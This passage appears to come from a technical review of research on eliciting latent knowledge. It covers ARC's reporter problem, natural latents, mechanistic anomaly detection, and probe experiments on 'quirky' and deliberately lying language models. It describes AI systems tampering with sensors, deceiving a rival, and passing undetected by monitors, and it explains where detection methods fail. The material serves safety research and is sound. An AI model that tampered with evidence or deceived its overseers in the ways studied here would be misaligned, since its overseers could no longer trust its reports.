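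Another reader noticed that the set of cases changes during the argument. It starts with only cases where the question has an objective answer, but the puzzle about values arises only in cases where it doesn't. Including those cases makes it much less plausible that a suitable predictor is always available, so it is unsurprising that assuming one leads to a strange conclusion. This seriously weakens the argument as an objection to ARC, which doesn't require correct answers in ambiguous cases.

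The process may also keep improving the reporter forever without making it useful. Suppose the question is whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology, and the easy set contains only simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. The first new reporter also handles a longer essay if deleting one blank space from the end makes it an easy case. The next one can delete two spaces, and so on. Every round settles new cases, but in the limit the reporter has learned only to ignore blank spaces at the end, and it still can't judge a difficult essay. The proponents agreed that they might need a stronger condition, such as requiring each round to settle a fixed percentage of the remaining cases. At 50% per round, ten rounds would leave less than 0.1% of the cases unsettled. It is much harder to believe that a method can meet this condition than that it can settle one new case per round.

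A real method also couldn't be guaranteed never to be wrong. If each round has a 1% chance of adding a false label, the chance that 100 rounds add none is about 37%. The proponents suggested training several reporters on the same labels and accepting a "yes" only when they all agree. If two reporters were each wrong in 1% of cases, independently, they would both be wrong in 0.01%. But a reader pointed out that they might be wrong in the same 1% of cases, and then the second reporter would add no protection. Giving one reporter cameras and another microphones may reduce the overlap, but both could still learn to imitate the same person, mistakes included.

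Several readers thought the whole scheme was confused, because a reporter's answers contain no new evidence. Someone who has already drawn every justified conclusion from some data can't learn more by adding those conclusions to it. The proponents accepted this but replied that the rounds might be steps in working out a single long conclusion. On this view, the question is how much can be concluded from the original labels.

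The labels on easy cases may do little to determine the correct answers to harder ones. One reader imagined two situations. Each easy case has the same label in both, but the correct answer to a harder case differs between them. If a reporter must never say "yes" wrongly and can't tell which situation it is in, it has to answer "no" to the harder case. The proponents replied that this reasoning would also make it impossible to teach a classifier to tell cats from dogs, since the labelled photographs always fit some other distinction too. But an ordinary classifier isn't guaranteed to avoid errors, so the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection.

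The vault has this structure because the labels fit both "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there". A conservative reporter could still answer "yes" whenever both are true, including for complicated plans that protect the diamond. But it would already need the direct translation to recognise those cases.

The proponents had hoped to prove that their hypothetical method was impossible, but they found no formal contradiction. They considered using self-referential questions, such as whether the reporter will answer "no" to this very question. Neither answer can be correct, but ruling out such questions would have no effect on questions about diamonds. A proof would also have applied only to automatic methods that learn from a limited set of cases, so people might still find the translation by studying a model piece by piece. The argument gives good reason to doubt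 that a method could extend human concepts without limit, but much less reason to doubt one that stops at clear cases.

### Concepts that every good model contains

Labels may not be the only source of information about a concept's boundaries. Babies can learn a new word from a few examples, which suggests that they have already identified most of the things a word could plausibly mean. If the structure of the world makes some concepts useful to almost any mind, a predictor might contain them too.

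Wentworth applied this idea to ELK in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* (2022). He hypothesised that what people recognise as "things" are natural abstractions, and that looking for such abstractions inside a predictor would reveal structure people can understand. He described the framework as still under development. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his research programme, separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical description, based on redundant information, captures them. It also criticises the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

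A more recent paper, by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proves when a translation must exist. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable quantities, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but they may explain them with different latent variables, or latents. The theorem uses three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
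- Mediation: in each model, the latent Λ explains all of the connection between the two quantities, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: *X*₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is *X*₂ alone.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. For example, in a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated portions of the gas. Measuring either portion reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about the other.

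Suppose Alice's and Bob's models agree on the observables and both latents satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can then be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, one function computes Alice's latent from *X*₁ and another computes it from *X*₂. Given Bob's latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the functions' results are independent too. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a fixed value. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

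For the converse, Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because once *X*₁ is known, *X*₂ adds no information about it. He could use *X*₂ instead. Alice can be certain of a translation in both cases only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also implies that if Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same two quantities, each latent determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names.

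### An example with coins

Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Alice's latent is the kind of coin, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two flips of the same coin. The flips are independent given the kind, so mediation holds. Redundancy fails, because a single head shows only that the coin is 90% likely to be the first kind. Bob can use the first flip as his latent and make exactly the same predictions as Alice about the two flips. But his latent leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin, compared with one bit for a fair toss.

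If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are instead batches of 1,000 flips, either batch reveals the kind almost perfectly, so any latent that explains the connection between the batches must also reveal it almost perfectly.

In an example by Wentworth and Lorell, the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians usually match, and on average the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is in real doubt only for the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is that close to one half. Those coins have about one bit of uncertainty each, so the average over all coins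 is about 0.06 bits.

Their general theorem limits the uncertainty that remains about Carol's first median once the bias is known. The limit is the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful argument halves this limit to 0.058 bits. Once the bias is known, the second batch gives no further information about the first, so the bias must predict that median at least as well as the second batch does.

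A person who thinks only in terms of "mostly heads" and "mostly tails" can get a nearly perfect translation from a model that represents the exact bias. The reverse translation fails because "mostly heads" could describe a bias of 0.6 or 0.9. The median isn't a natural latent, since it approximately satisfies redundancy but doesn't satisfy mediation. Even among coins that came up mostly heads, a high count in one batch makes a high count in the other more likely.

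These results allow for small errors, which matters because exact natural latents are rare in practice. Some pairs of quantities have no natural latent, even an approximate one. The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the evidence is divided. With 1,000 rolls of a biased die, treating each roll as a separate quantity gives a poor guarantee, because the error bound grows with the number of quantities. Grouping the rolls into two batches of 500 gives a much better guarantee.

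### What the theorem contributes to the reporter problem

The theorem partly answers the question in ARC's footnote by giving a reason to expect that translating functions exist for some concepts. It also limits the counterexamples the breaker can use. In ARC's counterexample to imitative generalization, the model that predicts best has no variable for "diamond". If that concept is a natural latent and the model meets the theorem's other conditions, some function of the model's variables still recovers it.

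But the theorem doesn't limit how long or slow that function may be. The human simulator could still be simpler or faster than the direct translator, as in ARC's counterexamples to penalties for size and running time. If real predictors shared most human concepts, the functions would probably be short and those counterexamples might never come up, but ARC's worst-case standard doesn't allow a builder to assume this.

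The choice of observable quantities causes another difficulty. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two parts of the vault's video, either part alone must determine any natural latent, so the latent has the same value in any two worlds with identical video, even if the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a translation of the fact the owner wants to know. One could choose other quantities, such as the stone's weight and the way it bends light. But the person and the predictor would have to agree on the probability of every pair of measurements, and they may not if the predictor knows about kinds of fake that the person has never imagined.

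Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and that this is hard. In the vault example, this is the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. A person's belief that the diamond is safe may also be close to a natural latent, since either what they say or what they write is usually enough to reveal it. A search of the predictor for natural latents could therefore find both the diamond's location and the person's belief about it, and the easy labels would fit both.

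Some human concepts may also have no counterpart in the predictor. Electrons are part of the environment, so a good predictor of physical events is likely to represent them somehow. But whether an explanation is "easy to understand" depends on how much effort a person needs to follow it, and an AI that thinks very differently may have no reason to represent anything similar.

Redundancy might nevertheless help a reporter decide when to stop extending a concept. In ordinary dogs, normal organs, a good appetite and survival over the following week nearly always occur together, but the mirrored dog has some of these without the others. A reporter that estimated the dog's health in several ways could answer "ambiguous" when the estimates disagreed, without knowing why anyone cares about dogs. Wentworth and Lorell don't propose this, and it would work only if somebody had chosen the right things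 to compare, since a reporter that compared the dog's heart with its lungs would find both normal.

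## Explaining predictions instead of translating them

ARC eventually stopped looking directly for a translation between the predictor's variables and human concepts. Instead, it asked why the predictor makes a particular forecast.

### Reasons for consistency

Christiano and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that researchers examine the "reasons" for a reporter's consistency. A consistency penalty tests only whether the answers fit together, but a direct translator and a human simulator give consistent answers for different reasons. If the translator reports that a thief came in and that the pedestal is empty, the answers agree because the predictor has inferred a course of events in which both are true. The simulator's answers agree because they all describe what one imagined viewer would coherently believe about the scene. Someone who could trace why the answers agree could therefore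 tell the two reporters apart without having to catch the simulator in a contradiction.

By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was focusing almost all of its ELK work on this approach. In a comment on ARC's new proposal, Christiano wrote that the penalties had been simple options that required no new philosophy, and that "we've given up on the easy outs".

### The usual reason for a reassuring video

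The Alignment Research Center's proposal, which Christiano developed with Mark Xu, needs no reporter:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts that picture in these cases.
3. Take a new plan whose forecast also shows the diamond, and check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
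4. If it does not, treat the plan as possible tampering.

The predictor forecasts a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, several cameras show it consistently from different angles, and it barely changes over time. ARC wants an explanation that starts from the predictor's parameters and inputs and works out how they produce this pattern. Saying that training made the predictor match reality is not enough, because that would be just as true if it had forecast a theft. If the predictor simulates atoms, the explanation might be that a stable arrangement of atoms reflects light in the same way from one frame to the next. When a thief puts a screen in front of the lens, the light no longer comes from those atoms, so the explanation fails even though the picture is the same.

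ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Unlike standard anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, it flags inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary.

A real explanation would combine many mechanisms. Tampering might be one of them, since the predictor may give it a small probability even in trusted cases. ARC therefore chooses a number ε larger than the share of the pattern that tampering could explain. It then considers every subset of the mechanisms that still explains at least 1 − ε of the pattern in the trusted cases. If any of these subsets fails to explain the new case, the method flags that case.

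Suppose that in the trusted cases the diamond appears safe 90% of the time because nobody tries to steal it, 9.95% because a lock holds, and 0.05% because of tampering, with ε set at 0.1%. An explanation that leaves out tampering still accounts for 99.95% of the pattern, which is enough, so the method flags a new case that depends on tampering. It doesn't flag a case in which the lock holds, because an explanation without the lock accounts for only 90.05%.

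A harmless mechanism that accounted for only 0.05% would also trigger the alarm. In ARC's extreme example, a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion. Any one of them can be left out, so every case looks suspicious. ARC considers such false alarms manageable, for instance by making ε smaller. It matters more that the subsets consist of whole mechanisms, because if individual cases could be left out, there would always be a subset that excluded only the new case.

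### What remains of ontology identification

This method doesn't require anyone to map every human concept onto the predictor's variables, and it has no reporter that could learn to imitate a person. In replies to comments, Christiano was willing to assume that the AI's model is "as mismatched and weird as possible", provided it produces the appearance of a stable diamond.

The remaining difficulty is deciding how much of the usual explanation has to stay the same. Suppose nobody attempts a robbery in any of the trusted cases, and the full-strength AI then stops a thief with an ingenious defence. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the method may flag this plan just as it would flag tampering. One commenter noted that a new cancer drug cannot cure anyone "for the normal reason" if there has never been a cure. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear on camera* for the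 normal reason, but may remain healthy for a new one.

That reply is reasonable, but it requires finding the point in the predictor's computation that corresponds to "the patient is healthy" and separates the causes of health from the appearance of health. Finding that point is still ontology identification, done one concept at a time.

### Finding gliders

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) works through this difficulty on the same grid of cells that ARC had used to compare reporters. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the paper's example, scientists who know nothing about the grid's rules have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later at a rate of 0.0001%, but the observed rate is 0.01%,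 a hundred times as high. The scientists suppose that something travels from A to B, and train a model that reproduces the readings.

The explanation for the excess starts with the assumption that all cells are independent, which predicts no connection between A and B. It then adds that the five cells of a glider appear by chance at about 0.004% of positions, that the space ahead of a glider is often empty, and that a glider passing A will reach B 100 steps later. This crude argument gives a rate of about 0.004%, much closer to what the scientists saw. To find out whether a glider caused a new A–B pattern, they check whether those five cells appeared and whether anything got in the way.

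Now suppose a "glider gun", a machine made of cells, fires the glider. Most people would say a glider caused the pattern, but part of the explanation was that gliders form by chance at the start, so the method flags an anomaly. The scientists may have no trusted examples of glider guns, since the only worlds that contain them may also contain AIs able to fake the sensor readings.

ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two readings. An acceptable explanation must account for both the connection between A and B in the trusted cases and each sensor firing in the new case. If one glider passed both sensors, any such explanation should also account for the connection in the new case, wherever the glider came from. If two separate gliders happened to hit the sensors at the right times, one can explain each reading without explaining the connection. In the vault, a camera and a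 pressure plate under the diamond would replace A and B. When a clever defence keeps the diamond safe, its safety causes both readings, whereas a tampering thief has to fake each one.

ARC was unsure whether this would work. It is unclear what a "connection" between two sensors means in a single case. One could also split the explanation into "gliders travel from A to B when some irrelevant cell is alive" and "gliders travel from A to B when it is dead". If the cell is rarely alive in trusted cases but is alive in the new one, leaving out the first part makes an ordinary glider look anomalous. ARC hoped that a good definition of explanation would exclude such splits, but it did not have one.

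### Causes that may be impossible to tell apart

The method also assumes that we can efficiently tell the usual cause of a forecast from an unusual one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) examines this assumption using a test for prime numbers.

The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by raising a smaller number *a* to the power *n* and dividing by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. Most other numbers soon fail, but the rare Carmichael numbers pass for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than one of those factors.

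A prime that passes the test corresponds to a diamond that looks safe because it is safe, and a Carmichael number corresponds to successful tampering. Someone who uses the test to search for a prime with an unusual property may find a Carmichael number instead, if few primes have the property but many other numbers do. The vault's search procedure could similarly find tampering.

Mathematicians do have a better test in this case. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing 2²⁸⁰, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If *n* is prime, a number whose square leaves 1 when divided by *n* must leave 1 or *n* − 1, so the remainder of 67 proves that 561 is not prime. Christiano was concerned that nobody knew how to get from the weaker test to the stronger one automatically. People had used the Fermat test for a long time before anyone found the stronger one, and gradient descent might likewise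 find a predictor without finding a way to distinguish its two kinds of success.

Christiano knew of no computation with two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could distinguish efficiently. But he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim would apply to every possible computation, and he did not think that failing to find a counterexample was strong evidence for such a general claim.

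If the claim is false, training penalties would fail too, because there would be no efficient honest reporter for gradient descent to find. Even perfect labels for every complicated case would not help. Christiano found this situation very strange, because in some sense the predictor would not know whether the diamond was there. He was reluctant to exclude it from ELK's failures, since the AI could still carry out a competent plan that disempowered people. As an alternative, he considered making the sensors so robust that tampering with them would be harder than the intended task, but he still disliked relying on them.

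### Searching for an explanation

The other open question was how to find explanations. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) divides the plan into defining "explanation" formally, finding explanations, and checking whether one applies to a given case. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months and considered finding explanations the main technical risk.

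ARC hoped that an explanation would need no more parameters than the model, so that training could search for both at once. The explanation might be far too long for a person to read, but that would not matter if a computer could check it. However, an explanation can be longer than the model. The rules of the Game of Life fit into about 200 bits, while the reason for some pattern in the sensor readings might be the behaviour of one particular arrangement of 250 cells. ARC answered that such an arrangement can affect the readings noticeably only if it often appears when the model runs, so a search that used about as much computation as running the model should find it too. ARC called this plausible but had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

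Ramana Kumar, a prizewinner in the ELK contest, objected that the proposal was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone even though the usual explanation for a reassuring picture still applies. But if the predictor knows the diamond is gone, that explanation does not apply. Kumar suspected that ARC had merely defined "knows" in a way that made its method correct.

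Christiano answered that one could look for cases in which people judge that a model knows the difference between two mechanisms but no explanation separates them. To avoid the word "know", one could instead look for a trained model that pursues a complex plan to deceive the sensors without any explanation that distinguishes this from normal operation. Either search would test the proposal, but nobody can complete either without a definition of explanation, so in 2022 Kumar's objection showed how unfinished the proposal was more than it refuted it.

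### Tests on "quirky" language models

Christiano also encouraged experiments. He thought existing models were too simple to provide hard cases of ELK but could already provide hard cases of anomaly detection. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a range of simple detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

Johnston and colleagues trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions in two ways. If a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, the model was supposed to answer correctly. If it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names, the model was supposed to follow a faulty rule of thumb, which sometimes gave the right answer. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, as examples of normal behavior. They then tested the detectors on hard questions with 12 other names from each group,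 to see whether the detectors could use the model's internal activity to pick out the Bob-like cases.

They measured success by the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen Bob-like case a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice-like one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over tasks, the best detector that used only trusted data scored 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. A detector that could also search for a second cluster in the unlabelled test cases scored 0.936 and 0.791.

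The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
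| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

On some tasks Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, yet most detectors still performed at about chance. Changing the method seldom helped. Detectors based on the model's internal activity mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, which suggests they were drawing the same distinction.

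Using more varied names also lowered the scores on several tasks. EleutherAI, Johnston and Belrose's research group, had obtained an average of 0.95 in an earlier experiment that used only "Alice" and "Bob". A detector could do well there just by detecting that "Alice" was missing, and more varied names made this shortcut less useful.

These experiments test a much simpler idea than ARC's. The detectors measured how far a model's internal activity was from normal, but did not search for an explanation of the model's answers. Their failures therefore do not refute ARC's proposal, but they show that an unusual way of producing an answer does not always stand out statistically, even in a small model with a deliberately planted anomaly.

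### Matolcsi's obstacles and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical that the plan would succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he asks which facts about a model need explaining. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because "Obama" followed "Barack" in its training data, and nothing in its computation explains this further. An explanation has to take some such facts as given. But if it also takes "the model behaves well when asked" as given, it could fail to reveal deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts to take as given. He also didn't see how a search with limited computation could focus on signs of scheming rather than on many irrelevant details.

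Matolcsi also expected more false alarms than his colleagues did. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots and the vault's AI shoots them down with a swarm of its own. He found it hard to believe that any method would classify this defense as the usual reason the diamond is safe and still classify tampering as unusual.

ARC hoped to distinguish honest plans from tampering by using the fact that unfinished tampering tends to produce inconsistent footage. Removing half the steps of an honest plan may let the thief escape with the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. Removing half the steps of a plan to fake the footage may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought the idea was clever but pointed out that it could make an honest AI look like it was tampering. If a robber is trying to fake the footage and the AI defends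 every camera, removing half of the AI's actions leaves half the cameras unprotected, and the footage becomes inconsistent. ARC had no answer to this case.

One ARC researcher replied that false alarms and unexplained facts about data were among the objections that worried them most. The researcher later agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic use of the method would face the problem of unexplained facts, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real-world data.

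In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder reply. ARC had previously been willing to accept some facts about computations without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now aimed to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to accept only facts about the outside world, preferring the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not select it. No one would have to decide in advance which details to explain. A single explanation, roughly as long as the model, would describe the structure the model had learned, and further computation would handle unimportant details when questions about them arose.

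This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line more clearly than ARC's earlier position did. It also makes the task much larger, and the researcher acknowledged that the changes moved the difficulty to the earlier steps of the plan.

### What ARC works on now

ARC now mainly aims to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a simple plan in which developers train the model to minimize how often a second model classifies its outputs as catastrophic. Testing the model on random inputs is too slow for this. If it fails on one input in a billion, a million tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures.

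ARC therefore wants to calculate the failure rate from the model's parameters. It calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. An overview that ARC had put online by June 2026 illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, their total is 40. A pollster would divide 40 by 1,000 and estimate 0.04. In the mechanistic estimate, the unchecked numbers are taken to average zero, because there is no reason to expect either score more often and the checked numbers are evidence only about themselves. The total of 40 is therefore divided by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004.

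For a trained model, the starting assumptions would be wrong, because training has put structure into the parameters. ARC plans to watch training, record each new piece of structure as it appears, and use it to correct the estimate. This reverses part of its 2021 position, when inspecting the finished model seemed the promising approach. Cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that people learn nothing from reading it that they couldn't learn from running it. ARC concluded that, in the worst case, waiting until training is over may be too late.

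The plan could help with ELK because an estimator that learns everything the model learns should also learn facts that no person knows. In the vault, it would learn the trick with the transistors at the same time as the predictor, and could count a plan as a failure if it used that trick. But someone still has to define failure, and the second model in *Competing with sampling* could be fooled by an output that only looks safe, as a person watching the vault's video could. The overview acknowledges that distinguishing a good world from one that people only think is good remains a real technical problem, and that ARC has recently spent very little time on what its models should be aligned to.

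Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to make that distinction. The overview lists it as an optional part of the programme, "mostly on the back burner", and reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In November 2026 the overview was still the newest post on ARC's blog. The blog also advertised a contest to improve estimates for networks with random parameters, a much easier case than trained networks.

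Christiano still draws this connection. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he rejoined the organisation as executive director, he said that explanations should eventually let developers define training goals in terms of the causes of what they observe. ARC had spent little time on this because he expected finding explanations to be the bottleneck. He thought it very likely that good explanations exist for all computations, but less than 50% likely that finding them is practical for neural networks. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

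### The forecasts and the second reduction

In 2021 ARC expected significant progress by the end of 2022. It put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. By the end of 2022 it had a new approach, a clearer idea of what an explanation might look like, and several precise questions. This is arguably significant progress, but it is hard to call it major progress on ELK, because ARC still lacked the definition on which everything depended. Nobody has found a worst-case solution or shown that none exists, so the 50% forecast is unresolved. Christiano's later figures of 20% and 10% are about different claims, so they do not show that he became less confident.

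The change of approach was an attempt at a second reduction. Christiano wrote in the November 2022 proposal that if finding explanations were the only step that failed, ARC would have reduced ELK to a purely algorithmic problem. He thought this would be worthwhile even if the algorithm proved impossible, because much of ELK's difficulty lies in stating what one wants. ARC also raised the worry that it might be playing a "shell game" by hiding the whole difficulty in the search for explanations, and defended the approach for much the same reason.

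The second reduction requires explaining how a model produces its outputs. This task is broader than ontology identification and would also apply to predictors that learn or plan while they run. It is less likely to leave out a difficult kind of predictor, but it may be harder than ELK itself, and could be impossible even if ELK is possible.

This approach shares the first reduction's main weakness: it lacks a step back to the original problem. ARC would still have needed a way to extend a solution to ontology identification to learned optimizers. Similarly, even if ARC learned to explain models, it would need a way to use the explanations to tell a safe diamond from a convincing picture of one. ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection for that step.

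## What experiments on language models show

According to Christiano and colleagues, people optimistic about alignment hope that training on easy questions will lead to honest answers on hard ones, and that ontology mismatch will never cause trouble in practice. Researchers can test the first hope on language models, which contain a great deal of knowledge yet often produce false statements.

Most of the tests use a linear probe, which is a very small reporter. Each layer of a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "true". Training changes the probe's weights but not the model. Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the same measure used for the anomaly detectors. Here it measures how reliably true statements get higher totals than false ones. Guessing again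 scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

### Searching for truth without labels

A reporter can learn to imitate whoever writes the labels, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no".
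2. Record the model's activations for both versions, and subtract the average for each kind so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe to give the "yes" version a probability *p* of being true and the "no" version a probability *q*, while making this quantity as small as possible: (*p* − (1 − *q*))² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalizes outputs of 0.5 for every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 1 and 0 give zero.

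Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, these probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. In a smaller experiment that is more relevant to ELK, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one to push the models toward wrong answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of its probe rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The bad examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this result depends largely on one model.

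Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions is consistent in the same way. Suppose a probe gives the "yes" version a probability of 1 if the question has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number, and gives the "no" version the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to one and neither is ever 0.5, so the probe gets a perfect score whatever the correct answers are. The theorem shows only that the score doesn't favor truth over other such properties, not that training will find such a probe or that a linear probe can express every property.

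Their experiments showed that training does find other features. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The unlabelled methods dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the methods' outputs matched Alice's opinion.

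In a subtler version, the prompt contained examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, and correct answers about everything else. The probes then had to classify new texts on which Alice had given no opinion. When the text was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

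These probes resemble ARC's human simulator. A person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so a check for consistency can't distinguish the two. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate checks to have the same weakness, because representing what different political groups and cultures believe helps a model predict text from the internet. They also note that, on the film reviews, the probe may have detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

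### Models that answer in two ways

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, again used labels, but only where people could trust them. They created the first "quirky" models, on which EleutherAI later tested anomaly detection. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 quirky models. As in the later tests, the models learned to answer correctly for "Alice" and to make a particular mistake for "Bob". On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 37 + 15 = 62 true and 37 + 15 = 52 false.

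Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best kind of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to copy Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 against the correct answers, and a probe trained on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%. It recovered more of the gap in more capable models, which supports the optimists.

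It would not satisfy ARC, because Mallen and colleagues did not try to defeat the probe when they chose their questions, whereas the vault's search procedure in effect would.

As in the vault example, the training data left two possibilities open. In Alice's cases, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to report either. When applied to Bob's cases, probes on the middle layers mostly still reported the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes reported Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on the kind of question it was trained on as at any other layer. This is close to ARC's idea of penalising a reporter for reading results that the predictor computes late, and it helped in real networks.

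Contrast-consistent search, which does not use labels, did not help. It recovered 54% of the difference when it used only easy questions and 15% when it could also use hard ones, though using hard questions was supposed to be its advantage.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the tie in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret, either 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the secret and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing well, until it lied to the rival every time. A probe on the last layer, trained to read the secret from conversations with allies, had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

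This score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true secret as the label, scored 1.000, so the last layer still contained the secret. The probe that scored 0.006 was trained only on conversations with an ally, where the secret and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same, so it could have learned to read either one. With a rival they are opposites, so the same probe scores 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. At earlier layers, probes trained only on allies read the secret correctly, as in the quirky models.

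The prompt states the secret, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of it rather than something the model had worked out. The vault's owner also cannot use the remedy, because the owner has no correct labels for the cases in which the system deceives people. A good record in trusted cases is not reliable evidence either. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes of Llama-3.1-8B both made no mistakes with allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

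### From easy questions to hard ones

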